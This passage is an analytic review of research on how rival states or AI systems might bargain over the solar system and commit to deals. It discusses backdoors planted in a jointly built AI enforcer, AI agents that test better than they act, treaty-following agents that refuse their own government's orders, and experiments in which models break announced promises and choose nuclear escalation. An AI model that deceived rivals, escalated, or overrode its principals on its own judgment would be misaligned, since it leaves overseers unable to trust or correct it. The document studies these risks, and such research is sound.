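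Automatic degradation punishes a first strike instead of preventing it. One version is a switch that cuts the power to B's military data centres when sensors detect that B has attacked. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a diplomatic precedent. If a party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so no country friendly to Iran could block their return with a veto.

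If A could forge the evidence of a first strike, it could trigger the switch, shut down B's data centres and then attack. Larger penalties make forgery more rewarding, so B would be most afraid to accept the penalties large enough to deter it if it became dominant. B could also avoid the penalty by building a second set of data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such a project could trigger the penalty, but they regard this as much more speculative.

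They think the United States would be very unlikely to agree today to give up so much control. A government that proved able to bind itself might also face demands for promises it had no good reason to make.

### Growing in step

The devices described so far have to restrain B after it has pulled ahead. Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, describes a way to keep B from pulling ahead. The two sides would expand in proportion, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or took more than its share. A's chance of winning a war would then stay roughly constant, which, by Powell's condition, would remove the reason for a preventive war.

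Such a promise can hold only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Moorhouse compares this kind of agreement to the SALT and START agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a more unusual precedent because it limited defences. Each country stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles, which made an attack by either less attractive. Rivals in space might similarly agree not to armour their solar collectors. The treaty lasted until 2002, when an American government with different priorities withdrew from it to build missile defences.

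Retaliation deters B less when B has a better chance of winning decisively by cheating. Suppose the agreement gives each side 50 a year. If B cheats and wins a decisive strategic advantage, it takes all 100 from then on. If the attempt fails, an arms race leaves B with 40 a year. B is risking 10 a year to gain 50, so it does better to cheat once its chance of success is more than one in six. If the arms race left B with 48 a year, a 4 per cent chance would be enough. Being more patient would not make B more likely to keep the agreement, because the gain and the loss would last equally long.

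Retaliation also has to be fast. Suppose A and B start with equal industry and agree to double it once a year, but B has machines that can double it every three months. If B breaks the agreement, its industry will be 19 per cent larger than A's after one month and 2.8 times as large after six. A would need equally fast machines to stop falling further behind, so the agreement works best if both sides have the faster design and neither uses it. Moorhouse worries that one side could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

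*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post on how advanced AI systems might make binding agreements with one another, points out that almost anyone will be honest while little is at stake. Years of keeping small promises therefore reveal little about what a party will do when it could eliminate its rivals and never have to deal with them again. One reader replied that the parties could use their early dealings to arrange for many small decisions instead of a few huge ones. For the solar system, that might mean releasing small groups of asteroids one at a time, each only after both sides had kept their word about the previous one.

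### AI systems that enforce a deal against their owner

Retaliation has a commitment problem of its own. Suppose B breaks the agreement and takes 90, leaving A with 10. A could still destroy 45 of B's 90, but B would respond by destroying half of what A had left. A gains nothing by retaliating after B has cheated, and B knows it. Moorhouse suggests that A could hand the decision to an AI system that would retaliate anyway. B would then expect to end up with 45 if it cheated and 50 if it kept the agreement.

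Using AI to enforce promises resembles Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles with very little human involvement. Moorhouse expects AI to be far less crude, since it could answer a small breach with a small penalty. The Soviet government hardly mentioned Dead Hand to outsiders, which, as *Commitment and credibility* notes, did not help make its response predictable.

B could use a similar system to bind itself. It would put an AI in control of enough of its own industry to cause serious damage if B broke the deal, and A would inspect the AI to check that it worked as B described. Both versions address the commitment problem. Unlike a bond in another country, the penalty would be inside B and would grow with B's economy.

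The off switch is the hardest part of the design. If B's government can override the system, it can break its promise, but without an override nobody can correct the system after a false alarm or a mistake in its instructions. A and B could each hold one of two keys, so that any change would need both governments' consent. They could then correct an error they both recognised, but A might refuse to turn its key if the error hurt only B.

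A simple device is easier for A to understand but cannot handle a complicated deal. *Commitment and credibility* notes that unusual weather contributed to false alarms in nuclear warning systems. An AI that could interpret a long treaty would handle such odd cases better, but its behaviour would be harder for A to predict. The same post suggests this may favour promises over threats, because B needs A's help to prove that a complex commitment is genuine. A will gladly inspect a device that protects it but has little reason to inspect one built to extort something from it.

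*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) examines a milder form of self-restraint, in which people or firms act through AI agents with built-in limits. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly by cooperating, but each gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. If the other player can identify the agent, cooperation becomes credible even though the user's preferences remain hidden. This would help if B's leaders might change, provided the new leaders had to use the same agent.

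*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the idea to the AI agents that may soon do much of a government's work. Under this proposal, the agents would obey the government unless an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider the plausible readings and estimate the chance that its action would breach the treaty. If that chance was too high, it would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative. The agents running B's mines could deliver A's share of the ore every month and refuse an order to stop.

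Maas and Olasunkanmi think ordinary AI agents would make treaties less trustworthy. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government does none of this. In experiments they cite, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Treaty-following agents would restore some of the resistance a government loses when it replaces its staff with AI.

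AI systems are already fairly good at the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock court for law students, and the judges gave them average to superior marks. The arguments were stronger in organisation than in reasoning. In other experiments, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law, but then based their answers on a general search of the literature.

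If an agent's stated reasons are not its real ones, A cannot easily tell whether the agent is reading the treaty fairly or in B's favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the two governments could test the agents on difficult cases until both accepted the results, without settling how the agents reach those results. But an agent might behave better in tests than in use. A clever agent might also reason that treaties bind states and so do not apply to it, unless the text explicitly covers AI agents.

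B has easier ways to evade the treaty than a legal argument. It could retrain the agents, or send the forbidden order to a company whose agents the treaty does not cover. Treaty-following AI would therefore be most useful against breaches that need thousands of agents in many departments, and much less useful against a small group that needs only one unrestricted model.

### An enforcer that both sides build

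Moorhouse also suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI systems that enforce the terms of their agreement. Such a force would act as an authority above states, which international politics lacks.

An enforcer weaker than B could still deter it, because the enforcer could fight alongside A. Suppose B has three times A's forces, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the forces involved. The agreement gives B 50 of the 100 units at stake, and fighting for all 100 would use up 10 units of B's resources, so B attacks if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. Against A alone, it has a 75 per cent chance. An enforcer a third as strong as B would lower that to 60 per cent, which is not enough for B to attack. If B had ten times A's forces, the enforcer would need to be more than half as strong as B.

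The enforcer must therefore keep growing as the lead widens, and B might stop paying for it. The rivals could give it its own mines and collectors, but that would make it a third industrial power in the solar system.

Moorhouse explains that nobody has managed to create a world police force because capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". He hopes AI could change this, since both sides would design the systems controlling the force and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

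Joint design also lets either side plant a backdoor in the enforcer. If B took control of an enforcer a third as strong as itself, its chance of beating A would rise to 80 per cent, leaving A worse off than with no enforcer. A fault in the enforcer's goals could be worse, because an AI force strong enough to hold back two great powers might be able to rule both. One reader of *Commitment and credibility* asked whether a central system more capable than everyone else would in effect be a singleton, a single power that nobody could oppose.

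A commenter on Moorhouse's Effective Altruism Forum article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, suggests going further, with the two countries building one "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". Neither country would have to fear the other's AI, but any mistake in defining the good could become permanent. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill proposes that major new institutions need renewal after a fixed period, as Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, did under its interim agreements.

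### Making the leader need its rival

Rivals who don't want a common army could merge some ordinary functions instead. Moorhouse cites the European Union as a precedent. Its early members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, for some, their currency. One explicit aim was to make war between members harder to imagine by making them depend on one another. In space, the rivals might share the traffic control that keeps their collectors from colliding, or each might make a part that the other's factories need.

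Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how far the stronger party's dependence protects the weaker one. His model concerns humanity and a much more capable AI, but the arithmetic applies to any unequal partners. If the stronger side could produce 80 per cent as much alone, it gains from cooperation as long as it gives up less than 20 per cent of the resources. Once it can produce 95 per cent as much alone, it gives up less than 5 per cent. If it no longer needs the weaker side at all, it concedes only as much as the weaker side could destroy, and as the stronger side grows, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

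AI and robots could end this dependence quickly. B might need A's chip factories today but have its own in five years, and it could build them openly without breaking any agreement. Until then, merged functions would give A some leverage to negotiate a stronger arrangement.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries develop AI together so that neither pulls ahead. They argue that AI is harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and schools, while one that gives up advanced AI also loses its medical and economic benefits. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so a leader can immediately give its rival an equal one. If both sides always had the best model, neither would have a reason to attack before it fell too far behind.

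A promise to share models would not be credible, because either government could secretly keep its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments combine leading American and Chinese companies into one laboratory, with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computers that run the models, since a country gains little from having the best model if it can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

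If the agreement to run a joint laboratory collapsed, both countries would leave with the same model and the same knowledge. This is a large advantage over a treaty in which B promises to share its gains later. Secret laboratories would still be a danger, but they would start with less computing power. If the two countries had equal computing power and B diverted a tenth of its own, the joint laboratory would have nineteen times as much as the secret one. B would have to withdraw all of its computing power to match A's. But a better training method could make up for some of that gap, and B's researchers would bring everything they had learned from the joint laboratory.

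The base model could also contain a hidden flaw that favoured one side, and both countries would be at risk if the model had harmful goals. Goldstein and Salib instead expect safety to improve, because a laboratory that isn't racing has more time to be careful.

Sharing an AI model would not equalize the other capabilities that matter in space. If the United States kept its lead in rockets, China could have an identical AI and still be unable to launch its machines in time. Unless the two governments divided the rockets as well, China would still face the kind of power shift that the laboratory was supposed to prevent.

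## Why capable negotiators may still fail

Rivals need inspections, bonds and enforcers because governments and today's AI systems are bad at proving what they know and at binding themselves to agreements. Optimists expect far more capable AI systems to be good at both, and so to have no reason to fight.

### The optimists' case

Two advanced AI systems could agree on how to divide the solar system without liking or trusting each other. Each would estimate how a war between them would end. If their estimates differed, they could pool their evidence, or agree to accept the result of a small or simulated war and then fight it. They would then divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. If A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, A would take 60 and B 40.

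Hidden strength would not prevent a deal if the rivals could bind themselves not to misuse each other's secrets before sharing them. A coming shift in power would not prevent one either, because the two systems could merge. They would build a successor AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty, a step Clifton calls a "value handshake", and give it control of everything they owned. Neither side would then face a rival that could overtake it, strike first or force it to spend on arms. If the successor could not divide a stake, it could draw lots, since the loser would have no army to resist the result.

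The optimists also argue, more generally, that if two agents reason their way into a war that both could foresee and would give something up to avoid, their reasoning is flawed. They think sufficiently able agents would notice this and look for a better way to decide.

Rivals that merge still have to bargain over how much weight their successor gives to each side's goals, and each would like more weight than the other wants to concede.

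### Why ability may come too late

In the 2022 series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask when research could prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton accepts that such systems may be much better than people at making promises and sharing secrets, but gives three reasons why they might still fight.

Letting a rival inspect one's AI may be too risky while AI is advancing quickly. Suppose A and B are equals whose industry doubles every three months, and A gives up three months of growth to build a successor AI that B can inspect. B is then twice A's size. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry, A's chance has fallen from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. A's chance would stay at 50 per cent if B paused too, but A cannot be sure that B has paused until it can inspect B.

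AI systems may also become able to do harm before they can make credible commitments. An early system might be able to fight a devastating war before it could design a trustworthy successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee its own future conflicts. Governments, similarly, have had nuclear weapons since 1945 but still cannot show a rival exactly how they make decisions.

Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. Whether a civilisation of many AI systems would fight over a given asteroid might depend on so many details that a rival could find out only by simulating the civilisation, which would take a lot of computation. The rival would also have to check that the simulated civilisation matched the real one.

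Better AI would probably remove the first two obstacles eventually, but rivals may have to divide the solar system early, when these obstacles are at their worst.

### Demands that cannot both be met

Clifton lists Fearon's causes of costly conflict between rational agents, then adds some that can operate even when a good bargain exists and both sides could keep it. For example, two rivals might both arm only because each expects the other to, or one might refuse to cooperate because it fears a rival that punishes cooperators. Clifton thinks both are unlikely and worries more about miscoordination, in which the two sides aim for different peaceful deals. Fearon's theory leaves out miscoordination because it assumes that rivals will find an efficient bargain if one exists.

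The most dangerous form of miscoordination is incompatible commitments, where two sides bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy everything, so any division is better for both than fighting. A must commit to a demand before learning what B has done. A thinks B either has committed to accept 30 or will demand 50.

If A demands 50, it gets 50 whether B accepts 30 or demands 50. If A demands 70, it gets 70 if B accepts 30 but nothing if B demands 50, because they fight. Demanding 70 is better on average if A thinks there is more than a 5/7 chance, or about 71 per cent, that B will accept 30. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 70. Their demands add up to 140, so they fight, even though each made the best choice given its mistaken belief about the other.

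A wide bargaining range usually makes peace more likely, but here it gives the two sides more room to aim for different settlements. Making war less terrible would not help either. If each side could expect 20 from fighting, A would demand 70 once it thought the chance of B accepting was above 60 per cent.

Better ways of committing do not solve this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Each could let its successor back down when the demands clash, but a rival that expects this has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a demand it cannot withdraw.

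Negotiators can still fail to agree even when their programs can read each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each owner's favourite time is worth 3 to that owner and 1 to the other, a third time is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. A sensible program might insist on its owner's favourite time but give way to a program that never gives way. If both owners expect the other to use this sensible program, each does best to submit one that never gives way. The meeting then doesn't happen, because the owners had to choose their programs before either could read the other's.

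### The race to commit first

Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If A is already committed to taking 70% of the solar system, B can only choose between accepting 30% and war. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

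Because committing first can be an advantage, AI systems are under pressure to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about their rivals. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. They meet years later and cannot avoid a war. In space, A might send machines to the asteroid belt with orders to defend 70 per cent of it, and have no way to recall them. If B did the same, neither government could stop the fight.

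*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post, originally argued that a superintelligence could resist the pressure to commit first by choosing its own commitment before working out what its rival would do. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and retreated to the narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, they can still keep the overlap from becoming a disaster.

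A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Clifton lists among the possible remedies, shows how this might work. If a side thinks its rival deserves 50 and the rival demands 70, it accepts with a probability just under 5/7. The rival can then expect slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more. If the side thinks its rival deserves 48 and the rival demands 52, it accepts about 92 per cent of the time. A small disagreement about fairness therefore creates a small risk of war, but even an 8 per cent risk is terrible if the war would destroy everything.

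People can do much better than this in the laboratory. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other set the lowest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could bind herself in advance, a purely self-interested responder would have been expected to demand 10 euros, but responders typically committed to about half. When both could bind themselves simultaneously, both mostly chose half. In later rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version, whereas players who could not commit kept wasting some through rejected offers.

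The power to commit made agreement more likely, which supports the optimists. But the players had an obvious split to aim for. In the solar system, equal shares could be counted by state or by person, and a strong state might consider neither fair. Each rival would probably think the most obvious standard was the one that favoured it.

### When better promises make better threats

A device that makes promises more believable also makes threats more believable. Suppose A threatens to destroy collectors worth 60 to B unless B hands over 20, and A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. B does better to hand over the 20 if it thinks the chance that A will follow through is more than one in three. If B puts the chance at only 30 per cent, it will refuse, and A has no reason to make the threat.

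Now suppose a better commitment device makes A's threats 40 per cent credible. Most rivals give in, but one in five has bound itself never to do so. A gains about 15 units on average by making the threat. It also carries out the threat against 8 per cent of its rivals, which destroys an average of 5.6 units per rival where none were destroyed before.

Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden threats and do more damage overall, and says unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this. If both sides could commit perfectly, they could bind themselves to a treaty without threats. The danger is greatest while commitments are credible enough to make threats work but too weak to make a treaty hold.

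*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* shows that when every member of a group must agree, an outcome that wastes part of the prize is always possible. Outcomes that waste nothing are possible only if the group is small enough and its members' commitments are likely enough to bind. Majority voting avoids the waste in the model, but a great power that loses a vote over Mercury could still go to war.

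### Softening the clash

Clifton suggests that rivals add fallbacks to their commitments. If their demands clash, they move to a second procedure, and if they disagree there too, to a third. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and the fallback gives each side 40 and wastes 20. If both demand 70, they lose 20 instead of everything.

The fallback also makes it safer to demand too much. In the earlier example, A would now demand 70 if it thought B had more than a one-third chance of accepting 30. Without the fallback, that chance had to be above 5/7. If the fallback gave each side 50, A would risk nothing by demanding 70. A fallback therefore has to leave both sides somewhat worse off than a fair deal would. The rivals also have to agree on it before their demands clash.

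A surrogate goal is something harmless that an AI treats as if it mattered. Clifton's example is an AI that responds to threats to simulate clouds as it would to threats against what its owners care about. A rival could then get just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and would hurt nobody if it carried out the threat. Surrogate goals reduce the damage from threats but not how much a rival can extort, because the AI gives in as often as before.

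The rival also has to believe that the AI would give in to threats against the surrogate goal as often as to threats against its original goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the AI may need to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, a system with nothing real at stake might set the AI's demands, and it could be reckless. A sensible safety rule could also get in the way. If developers forbade an AI to change its goals without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve it.

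Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the sides negotiate that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a version of Chicken to explain why this is useful. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. A coin toss to decide who dares would be worth 3 to each. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, both expect 5 and refuse the toss, so no deal can satisfy them both.

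Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players play a token game instead. Each player privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement sets the outcome for each pair of answers.

| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

In the token game, if both players write "dare", they really crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. If either writes "swerve", one player makes a complete concession that it would never make on its own, which raises their total payoff to 8, and they divide that total through a payment. Because every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, a player in either game should dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. Each can therefore agree to the token game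 while still expecting to win.

The method requires both sides to bind themselves beforehand. It also assumes that they would play the token game exactly as they would have played the original game. That assumption seems safer for a consistent machine than for a government, which might well become bolder once it knew that the payoff from a clash would be −2 instead of −9.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. If two sides each demand 70 of 100 units, a side that gave in completely would get 30. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the result as a guarantee that no side does worse than that, so at most 40 units would be wasted instead of 100. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, and that each side is sure its rivals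 will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or earlier AI systems might make commitments that rule out these improvements. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

### How current AI agents behave

Researchers can now test how AI models with conflicting goals behave, although today's models are far less capable than the ones the optimists have in mind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models play six simple games in which they publicly announced a move and then made one. The models broke their word in about 57 per cent of the scenarios, and when they did, most models usually gave no written sign that they knew they were breaking a promise.

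In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models play games for ten rounds and recorded their private plans. When a model broke an announcement, it had usually planned to do so. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one kind of negotiation is weak evidence of honesty in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk, which left one side worse off throughout.

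Training can make agents worse at finding deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained to maximise their own gain bargained harder and less honestly. When one trained model played both sides, its offers went past the point where the other side would walk away, and the two sides together earned less than before training. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested whether agents could write contracts with each other and found that they did poorly when their positions were unequal, the case that matters most when one rival is pulling ahead.

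Other experiments simulate a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early one in which AI models ran eight nations for 14 simulated days, and none of them de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

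At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. About 70 per cent of the time, models did what they had announced. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Credibility alone did not keep the peace. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides' threats were highly credible, and the game ended in a knockout on turn seven. GPT-5.2 was just as credible against its own copy, but neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The two pairs differed in what each side believed the other was willing to do.

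These games do not show how likely an AI-advised government is to start a war. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the models had little to gain from compromise. In every game about a shift in power, models argued for acting before the balance changed, but the instructions in at least some of those games said that the opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran the games only in English and asks whether other languages might encourage more restraint.

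Agents can also fail without any threats. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves everyone. In its 77 scenarios, several users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for the single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

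One agent acting for everyone usually did better, which the optimists could take as an argument for merging. But that agent had no side to protect, and the users had already given it their requests. Rivals in space would first have to agree on what to tell a shared agent.

Some of the teams' failures resemble a race to commit. In one set of scenarios, agents arranged a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had seen it before committing in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a rule that no agent could commit until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun without the rule. Rivals could similarly agree that no demand would become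 binding until each side had seen the other's, although a government that wanted to go first would have little reason to comply.

Bargaining experiments with language models are more informative about procedures than about the risk of war, because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives who all had to approve a plan. One representative chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and two of the four would have benefited everyone. The proposer chose one of those two in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would produce. The voters approved every plan that benefited everyone, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed every other plan.

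## Agreeing on shares before a leader emerges

Rivals who wait until one of them has pulled ahead will have to bargain with a leader that needs very little from anyone else. If they agree while any of them could still win, the deal also works as insurance, because each side gives up its chance of taking everything in return for not risking the loss of everything. Both sides can gain from this insurance only while the outcome is uncertain, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only before the house is struck by lightning. Moorhouse argues for such early deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*.

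### What each side would accept

In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both know this and agree on the odds. Each values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit has a value of 0 and 10,000 units have a value of 4.

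A side with chance p of winning therefore expects a value of 4p from the race. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the race, is 10^(4p) units. At even odds, this is 10², or 100 units. The race would give it about 5,000 units on average, but it would accept any guaranteed share above 100 to avoid a 50% chance of ending up with 1.

The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received their certainty equivalents.

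| Odds | Stronger side accepts more than | Weaker side accepts more than | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90–10 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95–5 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99–1 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Both sides would accept an even split until one of them has more than a 92 per cent chance of winning. Above that, they can agree only on a split that favours the likely winner.

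Rivals can also make early deals despite some distrust. Suppose A fears that B will break an even split and leave it with 1 unit. If each side is equally likely to win the race, A prefers the deal as long as it thinks B is more than 54 per cent likely to keep its word. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would need to be 97 per cent sure of B. So a commitment device too weak to satisfy a clear leader might be good enough for evenly matched rivals.

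### Why the gain shrinks as the odds become clearer

Moorhouse proves that the expected gain from a deal can only fall with time. The proof starts from the fact that today's estimate of p already includes everything both sides expect to happen. If they expected p to be higher next year, they would raise their estimate now. News may raise or lower the estimate, but on average it stays the same.

The gain is also a concave function of p, because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))), is always negative. The gain is largest at even odds and falls faster and faster towards either extreme. Moving away from even odds therefore reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards them would increase it.

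Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and next year's news will move this to either 99 or 81 per cent, with equal probability. The gain from agreeing on shares is 6,016 units now. After the news, it will be 879 units if A's chance rises and 8,256 if it falls, an average of 4,568. Because the gain is a concave function of A's chance of winning, Jensen's inequality implies that no pattern of news can raise the average gain above its current level.

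Even if the gain is smaller next year, the sides can still share all 10,000 units then. By waiting, they lose certainty about their shares. If they always split the gain evenly, A would get 6,989 units by signing now and B would get 3,011. By waiting, A would get either 9,560 or 5,866, and B either 440 or 4,134. A values its gamble as much as 7,488 guaranteed units, so it would rather wait, but B values its own at only about 1,350. If B offers A 8,000 now and keeps 2,000, both do better than by waiting. So a leader may have good reason to hold out for better terms, which the weaker side has good reason to grant quickly.

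### What a second billion suns is worth

All this depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If both sides valued the last unit as much as the first, each one's certainty equivalent would be its average result. At even odds each would demand half, and at 90–10 they would demand nine-tenths and one-tenth. At any odds, the only gain from a deal would be avoiding the damage from fighting, and that gain would not shrink as the odds became clearer. The sides would still have a reason to hurry if a growing lead would let one of them win without much damage.

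Many goals need very little of the universe. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and people who want humanity to survive on Earth. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich also needs little. People who want as many happy lives as possible would need far more, as would AI systems that maximize the amount of something.

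A deal can benefit both sides even if only one of them is averse to risk. If A has logarithmic values and B's are linear, then at even odds A accepts anything above 100 and B anything above 5,000, which leaves a gain of 49 per cent of the total to divide. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which works although the insurer hardly minds the risk. But B will get at least half of the total and probably much more, so a government that expects to bargain this way has a reason to pretend that its values are linear.

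Wealth may change what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that people who have satisfied their ordinary wants will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they tire of most slowly. This could be helping others, but it could also be thousands more years of bliss, galaxies to own as collector's items or shrines to themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth earns, and this is weak evidence that the rich do not simply turn altruistic. A bargain struck now might satisfy people who would be very hard to satisfy once rich, which is another reason to settle early.

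The same effect appears in Moorhouse's model if nobody can end up poor. Suppose the winner would keep 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000. Each side's certainty equivalent at even odds rises from 100 to 3,000, and the gain from a deal falls from 98 to 40 per cent. Rivals who trust each other to be generous in victory therefore have less reason to agree on shares in advance.

Agreeing on shares early gains nothing if each side cares about how many times richer it is than its rival, measured on a logarithmic scale. An even split is then worth exactly as much to each side as an even chance of winning.

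Some moral views might make very large gains matter less. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, proposes that each additional life or experience adds less value if many very similar ones already exist. On this view, a second billion suns full of copies of the same lives would add much less than the first. But MacAskill suggests that the added value falls only once there are many near-duplicates, and that there may be trillions of trillions of kinds of life or experience to create, so someone who held this view could still want nearly all of one solar system.

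When the rivals are themselves AI systems, developers may have some influence over their appetite for risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. An AI that valued every unit equally and had an even chance of taking over the universe would need to receive more than half of it to stay peaceful. In one example, a cautious AI with the same chance would settle for about $394, even if it thought people were only 51 per cent likely to pay. The approach fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. It also requires developers to succeed in making an AI cautious when it has otherwise turned out badly.

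### When both sides expect to win

If both sides value resources logarithmically, they can disagree a lot about the odds and still find a deal. When each is 90 per cent sure that it will win, each accepts anything above 3,981 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a fifth of the total over. If they value resources linearly, two sides that are each 60 per cent sure would demand 12,000 units between them, which is more than the total.

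Disagreement about bargaining power delays a deal more if both sides expect events to show who is right. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), models bargainers who are each optimistic about their own bargaining power. If their beliefs are firm, they agree at once, because neither hopes to change the other's mind. If they expect to learn quickly, each waits for events to change the other's mind, and they agree only once learning slows. They can wait a very long time if they are patient.

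Suppose A and B both expect a decisive test of their AI systems next year. Each thinks the test is 80 per cent likely to favour it and 20 per cent likely to favour its rival. The favoured side would then have a 99 per cent chance of winning the race. If they agree after the test to split the gain from not racing evenly, the favoured side will get 9,560 units and the other 440. Each therefore values waiting at about 5,170 guaranteed units. Together they would need more than 10,300 units to sign now, but only 10,000 are available, so they wait, although each values the race itself at only about 1,500.

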